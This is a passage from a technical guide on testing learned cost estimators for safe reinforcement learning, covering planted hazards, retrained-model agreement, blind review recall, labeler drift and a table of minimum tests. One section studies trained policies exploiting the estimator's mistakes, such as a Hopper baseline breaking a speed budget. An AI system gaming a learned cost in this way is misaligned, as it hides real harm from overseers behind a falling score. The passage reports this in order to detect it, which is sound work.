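$$R_{\text{cross}}(k) = \frac{\text{mean } \tilde c \text{ in a 5-step window at } t^*+k}{\text{mean } \tilde c \text{ over the episode}}$$

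Low and colleagues present the values only in charts. They conclude that TraCeS assigns little credit to zero-cost steps and concentrates it near the crossing, and they found this concentration on all four tasks for which they show credits around the crossing. This is good evidence that the credits are not spread evenly over the episode, which is a minimum requirement for useful step scores.

However, scores with a ratio below 1 can still put much of the credit on harmless steps. The share of credit that these steps receive is *R*₀ multiplied by their share of all steps. If 970 of 1,000 steps are harmless, an *R*₀ of 0.5 means that 48.5% of the credit is misplaced. The copied labels of the hundred drives average 0.31 on allowed steps and 0.40 overall, so their *R*₀ is 0.77, even though two thirds of the credit falls on cruising and close following.

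A higher *R*_cross isn't always better either. Suppose a robot has a budget of 25 and speeds for 30 steps in a row during a 1,000-step episode. The true costs have an *R*_cross of 33 at the crossing. Assigning all the credit to the 26th speeding step gives an *R*_cross of 200 and a perfect *R*₀ of 0, but ignores the other 29 costly steps. The two ratios therefore show whether credit lies near the crossing, but not whether it reaches every step that used up the budget.

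When a real task has no true cost, calculating either ratio requires reviewers. For *R*_cross, they only need to note the time of the first violation, *t\**, in a sample of episodes. For *R*₀, they would have to mark stretches in which they are sure that nothing costly happened. A good result in a simulator is only indirect evidence for the real task, because the simulated labels came from a simple sum of costs.

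### Plant hazards at known times

When the true cost is unknown, a tester can add a hazard whose rule is known. For example, a program inserts a forbidden maneuver at a random step in some episodes, labels those episodes unsafe and retrains the estimator. If *t*ᵢ is the step of the planted hazard in episode *i* and *t̂*ᵢ the step with the highest credit, the hit rate over *N* planted episodes is

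$$\text{Hit}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{|\hat t_i - t_i| \le k\}$$

With 400 steps and *k* = 5, a random guess succeeds about 2.7% of the time. The planted episodes should contain no other violation, because the highest credit could correctly go to that violation instead of the planted one.

A model that finds the hazard may also have learned something else that merely separates safe episodes from unsafe ones, so finding the hazard isn't enough. *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning* (Raff and Holt, 2023) presents three tests that expose this problem. In the presence test, a bag is positive if it contains a positive member. During training, every negative bag also contains a conspicuous marker, so the rule "no marker means positive" fits the labels perfectly. At test time, the marker appears in the positive bags instead. A model that relied on the marker then gets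 the labels backwards, while a model that learned the real rule is unaffected.

The other two tests use a rule that requires two kinds of member together, like the loose load carried at high speed. One of them adds the same marker. In the other, negative bags contain only one of the two kinds. It appears once or twice in a training bag but 35 to 40 times in a test bag, which misleads a model that counts members without distinguishing between the kinds. Raff and Holt measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a positive bag above a negative one. A model fails if its AUC is above 0.5 in training and below 0.5 in the test.

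| Model | Presence | Two kinds, with marker | Two kinds, with changed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (highest member score decides) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| MI-Net (combines members first) | 0.000 | 0.827 | 1.000 |
| Attention pooling | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| Transformer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Graph network | 0.000 | 0.678 | 0.000 |
| Label copying | 0.998 | 0.732 | 0.180 |

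On the presence test, four prominent neural networks had an AUC of 1.000 on the training data and 0.000 on the test data. A fifth hardly learned the task at all. These are strong results because each test used 10,000 new bags and a model that followed the rule could have solved it perfectly. Raff and Holt stress that passing proves little. Label copying passed the presence test even though, by design, it does not use the any-unsafe-step rule.

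In driving data, the marker could be a seat sensor that registers a safety driver. If a safety driver was present only in the safe drives, an estimator might learn that an empty seat means danger. mi-Net avoids this because it scores each member alone and labels the episode by the highest score. An estimator with memory, such as TraCeS's or RCI's, could still make this mistake by assigning the whole cost at the end of the episode because the sensor had stayed off.

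*A Vector Symbolic Approach to Multiple Instance Learning* (2025) presents a later method and claims that it is the only one with non-trivial accuracy on all three tests. When comparing accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, the paper sensibly separates models that pass the presence test from those that fail it. The same test would suit the method in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which learns scores for reasoning steps from outcome labels, because it starts from the same assumption about bags. The test is most important for small data sets, since *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) describes models trained on scarce bag labels as especially prone to such shortcuts.

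### Retrain the model, remove steps and review a sample

Retraining reveals which credits the labels left open. Train *M* estimators from different initial weights, let *K*ᵢ be the *k* steps with the highest credit under model *i*, and average the overlap over all pairs:

$$O_k = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|K_i \cap K_j|}{k}$$

If two models each picked ten steps at random from a 400-step drive, their picks would overlap by 2.5% on average. A low overlap between the models' ten highest-scoring steps means the credits depend on the starting weights, as they would for close following in the 90 drives whose labels fitted any value of *p*_F. A high overlap is weaker evidence, because every model can make the same mistake. Retraining on episodes from a different policy can expose a shared mistake. For example, the copied-label score of close following changes with the mix of drives.

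A deletion test removes the highest-scoring steps *K* and measures how much safer the estimator then rates the episode:

$$D = \hat p(\tau \text{ without } K) - \hat p(\tau)$$

The tester compares *D* with the effect of removing the same number of random steps. But for a model that multiplies step factors, the result is almost predetermined. The two models of C F X both start from a probability of about 0.02. Removing X from the model that assigns the low factor to X, or F from the model that assigns it to F, raises the probability to 0.97 in both cases. So *D* only measures whether the score depends on the steps the model identified.

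To check whether a step actually made the episode unsafe, someone has to judge the altered episode independently of the model. A labeler shown the drive with F replaced by cruising would still mark it unsafe, so the model is wrong to attribute the unsafe label to F. In a simulator, the replay tests described earlier also check this, and they let the policy respond to the change. For text, an engineer can delete a tool call from the log, but should then have the agent continue from that point, because the remaining logged actions may no longer make sense.

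Human review is the last test, and often the only one available for real recordings. Reviewers should see short clips with enough context to judge them, in random order and without the scores. Some clips must come from steps that the estimator didn't flag. Otherwise the review measures precision and leaves recall unknown:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{N_f\, v_f}{N_f\, v_f + N_u\, v_u}$$

*N*_f and *N*_u are the numbers of flagged and unflagged clips, and *v*_f and *v*_u are the shares in which reviewers find a violation. Suppose 1,000 of 40,000 clips are flagged, and reviewers find violations in 80 of 100 flagged clips and 2 of 200 unflagged ones. The flagged clips would contain about 800 violations and the unflagged clips about 390, so recall is only about 67%. Because reviewers found only two violations in the unflagged sample, the 95% range for recall runs from about 37% to 94%, even if the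 80% precision is treated as exact. Most of the extra reviewing time should therefore go to unflagged clips.

### Failures that any method can have

Harmless steps get high scores when they usually accompany hazards, as close following did in the hundred drives. Low and colleagues say that a step tends to get a high estimated cost if it appears disproportionately often in rejected episodes, which is an association and doesn't establish that the step is harmful. This problem shows up when reviewers see nothing wrong in clips with high scores. The best correction is to label safe episodes that contain the suspect step. Checkpoints just before and after the step also help because they can be compared, though Low and colleagues note that sparser checkpoints leave fewer such comparisons within an episode.

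The recorded state may also omit a cause, such as the loose load that makes acceleration unsafe. The estimator's accuracy then stops improving even with more labels, and nearly identical recordings keep getting opposite labels. Labeling some episodes twice shows whether careless reviewing is the problem instead, because a careful reviewer who can see the load will give each episode the same label both times. Recording the load, or at least whatever the reviewer uses to judge it, fixes the problem.

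When a hazard occurs long before the label, the network has to retain information about it over many steps and distinguish it from later steps that could also explain the label. Credit then concentrates near the end of the episode or just before each checkpoint. An engineer can measure this by planting hazards at different distances from the label. If the hit rate is 80% at 10 steps before the label but 15% at 300 steps, the engineer shouldn't trust the credits over long delays. Earlier checkpoints usually help more than a larger network.

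When nearly every episode has the same label, there are few episodes with the other label to compare against. If 98% of episodes are unsafe, a model that always predicts "unsafe" has 98% accuracy. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on safe and unsafe episodes, is 50%. Gelo and colleagues warn that recordings dominated by unsafe episodes can make a policy too conservative, and that too few safe examples may give it too little guidance. Shorter segments or an easier starting task produce a more even mix of labels.

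Label imbalance does not always hurt, and *Multi Instance Learning For Unbalanced Data* (2018) found that it can make a learner more resilient to dependence among the members of a bag. The hundred drives suggest one way this could happen, since the 80 extra safe drives lowered the copied-label score for close following while making the labels less balanced. The effect depends on whether the episodes with the common label are varied and include the harmless steps suspected of being unsafe.

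Near the safety boundary, a small scoring error can leave violations unpenalized. This could happen just beyond the limit of 0.7 in the *Circle* tasks, for example. Training for reward often pushes the policy towards this region, where retrained models give different scores and results vary between training runs. More labels near the boundary help, as does training against a stricter limit than the actual one. The gap between the two limits should be based on the estimator's errors on planted or reviewed cases.

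A labeler's standard can drift. If a reviewer becomes stricter halfway through, the estimator fits a mixture of two rules, since RLSF and TraCeS both keep old labels. Low and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reasonably consistent labeler. They cite their experiment with a threshold of 50 as evidence of robustness to a changed boundary, but the threshold stayed fixed within each run, so the experiment doesn't test drift. The simplest safeguard is to slip the same 50 episodes into the reviewer's work every month. Random errors change labels in both directions, whereas drift changes them mostly in one. If *a* episodes go from safe to unsafe and *b* go the other way, McNemar's test uses

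$$\chi^2 = \frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}$$

With 12 changes one way and 2 the other, the test statistic is 7.1. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than about 5% of the time. The team should then fix the written rule and relabel or discard the older labels that conflict with it.

Labelers may also judge a decision by its outcome, which depends partly on luck. Suppose one car in 20 that runs a red light hits something, and the reviewer marks only those drives unsafe. If nothing else affects the labels, RLSF gives running a red light a safety score of 0.95 and an estimated cost of zero. Its guarantee of caution fails because 19 of the 20 labels break the rule that the proof relies on. To detect this, a second reviewer can judge the same recordings with the ending cut off. If the verdicts depend on the ending, the team should label decisions before revealing outcomes, or replay each decision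 many times and label its average risk.

### When the policy finds the estimator's mistakes

A fixed set of test episodes can't show how an estimator will perform once a policy trains against it, because the policy may turn to behavior that the labels never covered, such as driving on the hard shoulder. Chirra and colleagues note that their cost model is prone to errors in such unfamiliar states.

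Choosing the option with the lowest estimated cost adds to the error, even if the estimates are unbiased, because it favours options whose costs are underestimated. Suppose a policy can choose among ways of driving that all have a true cost of 1, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The lowest estimate averages 0.44 with 20 options and only 0.03 with 1,000, so the underestimate grows as the policy searches more options.

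*Causal confusion* makes such mistakes systematic. A learned cost or reward is causally confused if it depends on a feature that correlated with the outcome in the data but did not cause it. The seat sensor is one example, and Raff and Holt's marker is another, measured in classifiers. Causal confusion does more harm with a policy than with a classifier, because the policy can change the feature without removing the danger.

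In the example of the hundred drives with copied labels, suppose a slow lorry causes both the close following and the cutting in. If training produces a policy that cruises wherever the old one followed closely, but cuts in just as often, the average estimated cost per drive falls by 17%, from 1.20 to 0.99. The true cost stays at 0.40 because the same 40 drives are still unsafe.

One of Low and colleagues' results looks like exploitation, though they did not test for it. On Hopper, their Cost-Threshold baseline with 1,000 labeled episodes earned 1,783 points, more than any other method in the comparison, but its policies broke the speed limit on an average of 487 steps, against a hidden budget of 25. With 5,000 labeled episodes and a budget of 50, the average was still 408. The policies may have found unsafe behavior that the learned cost scored as safe. The same results could also come from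 a learned threshold that was far too high, or from training that never satisfied the learned constraint. Telling these explanations apart requires the final policy's estimated cost, its true cost and the learned threshold.

PPO-Lagrangian sometimes exceeds the cost limit even when trained on the true cost, so a fair test of exploitation includes a policy trained on the true cost with the same algorithm.

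Outside a simulator, the signal to watch is the gap between the estimator's forecast and fresh labels on randomly chosen episodes from the current policy:

$$G = \bar p - \hat s, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat s(1-\hat s)}{n}}$$

Here *p̄* is the estimator's average probability of safety and *ŝ* is the share of *n* sampled episodes that the labeler marks safe. If the estimator predicts 95% and the labeler marks 40 of 50 episodes safe, the gap is 0.15, or 2.7 standard errors. One such gap could reflect a change in the labeling standard, which the repeated episodes would reveal. A gap that grows from round to round while the estimated cost falls suggests that the policy is exploiting the estimator. If the labeler marks every sampled episode safe, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but even after 100 safe labels out of 100, the true violation rate could still be about 3%.

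The best remedy is to label the new behavior and refit the estimator before training continues. Training on the highest cost given by several retrained models makes it harder for the policy to exploit one model's mistake, but doesn't help with mistakes the models share. With fixed recordings, no new labels are possible, so Gelo and colleagues use an algorithm that keeps the policy close to recorded behavior. This limits how far the policy can move into states where the costs are guesses, but also how much it can improve.

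### Which test each use requires

The minimum tests below are based on the failures described above. They are a matter of judgment, because no experiment has shown how well an estimator must do on each test to be safe to use.

| Intended use | Minimum test to pass | Finding that should stop the use |
|---|---|---|
| Train a policy in a simulator | Its true cost stays within the limit about as reliably as when the same algorithm uses the true cost | Estimated cost falls while true cost stays level or rises |
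| Train a policy for the real world | Planted hazards, then fresh labels on random episodes in every round | The labeled safe rate falls more than two standard errors below the forecast |
| Choose clips for people to review | Blind review of flagged and unflagged clips | Flagged clips contain violations no more often than random clips |
| Report where a rule was broken | A high hit rate on planted hazards at realistic delays, and agreement across retrained models | Credit follows a planted marker, or retrained models pick different steps |
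| Warn before a violation | Forecasts on new episodes from the current policy that leave time to act | Warnings come too late, or false alarms lead operators to ignore them |
| Explain a cause or assign blame | Replays with a stated substitute action and continuation policy | Replacing the step leaves the risk unchanged, or nobody can run the replay |
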